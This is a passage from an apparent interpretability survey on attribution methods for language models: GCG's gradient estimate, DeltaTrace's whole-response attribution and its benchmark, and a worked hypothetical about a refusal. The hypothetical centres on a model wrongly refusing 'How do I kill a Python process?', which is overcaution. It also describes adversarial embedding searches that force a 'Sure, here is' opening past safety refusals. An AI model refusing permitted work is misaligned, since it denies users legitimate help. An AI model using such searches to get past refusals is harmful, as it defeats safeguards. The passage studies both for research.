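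Their analysis of Greedy Coordinate Gradient is also a test of input-times-gradient. To shortlist replacements for a token, the search estimates the change in loss as

(e_new − e_old) · ∇L,

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the current token and its replacement. Apart from the sign, this is the input-times-gradient score of the current token with the replacement as its baseline. In the toy model, the formula predicts that replacing "now" with "friend" lowers the loss by 0.73, and the actual fall is 0.62. The estimate is much less reliable in a real model. Among the candidates that Cardoso and colleagues drew from the top of the shortlist, improvements occurred almost equally often at every rank, though the largest ones were concentrated near the top.

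### Attribution for whole responses

Modern language models write long answers, so a useful attribution has to explain many output tokens together. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, explain the probability of a complete, fixed response y. They run the model once on the original prompt x₁ and once on a reference prompt x₀, in which an end-of-text token replaces every token under study. The quantity to explain is

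ΔF = log p(y | x₁) − log p(y | x₀).

Ordinary backpropagation uses the slope at one point, which is exact only for tiny changes. DeltaTrace replaces it at each operation with the secant slope, the change in output divided by the change in input between the two runs. For f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the secant slope from 0 to 2 is 1/2, so the input's score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the same as with integrated gradients. In a full model, a token's score is the product of its change in embedding and the slopes carried back to it, and the scores of all tokens add up to ΔF. A token supports the response if its score is positive and opposes it if the score is negative. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

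On 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B, Liang and colleagues deleted tokens in order of their attribution scores and measured how quickly the response became improbable. DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on ten of the tasks. FlashTrace, a recent competitor, did better on the three that required several keys at once. In tests where relevant sentences were hidden among distractors, DeltaTrace found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant sentences than FlashTrace. The deletion test may favour DeltaTrace because deletion is similar to the masking used to define its scores.

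The sum of the scores is measured from the two runs, but how it is divided among tokens depends on conventions. For example, when two quantities that are multiplied together both change, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally between them. The reference prompt is also a choice, and a prompt full of end-of-text tokens is an unusual input. A score therefore describes a token's share of the effect of masking everything under study, which may differ from the effect of replacing that one token with another word.

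### One refusal studied by attribution, search and both

Suppose a user asks, "How do I kill a Python process?" and the model answers that it can't help with harming animals. DeltaTrace could compare the probability of this exact refusal with and without the words of the question. If the difference in log probability is 6 nats (units of natural logarithm), the question makes the refusal about 400 times as probable. The scores might be 7 for "kill", 1.5 for "Python", −2.5 for "process" and zero for the rest. These scores suggest that "kill" caused the refusal and that "process" did too little to counteract it. Replacing "kill" with "stop" and asking again would test this directly.

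An embedding search would leave the question unchanged and look for extra vectors that make the model begin with "Sure, here is". It would very likely succeed, as such searches usually do on safety-trained models. Success would show that the refusal can be overcome and, if the answer is correct, that the model contains the information needed to end a process, but it would not show why the model refused.

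A researcher can combine the methods to answer questions that neither can answer alone, such as whether "kill" is enough to cause the refusal. The researcher would hold that word fixed and search over real tokens in the other positions. If the model answers "How do I kill a Linux process?", then "kill" was not enough, and its combination with "Python" is worth investigating.

Attribution can also help explain how the probe works. The researcher would score the original refusal again with the optimised vectors in place, giving the vectors scores as well as the other parts of the input. If "kill" still contributed about 7 nats and the vectors had large negative scores, the probe would be outweighing the word. If the score of "kill" had fallen to almost zero, the probe would more likely be changing how the model interprets the word.

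Mask learning could then locate the effect inside the model using two pairs of inputs. The first pair would differ only in whether the optimised vectors or equally long random vectors follow the question, and the second only in whether the question contains "kill" or "stop". If the same components ranked highly for both pairs, the probe would probably be acting on the mechanism behind this refusal. If different components ranked highly, the probe might be forcing an agreeable opening by some other route, and its success would be poor evidence about why the model confused a computer program with a snake.
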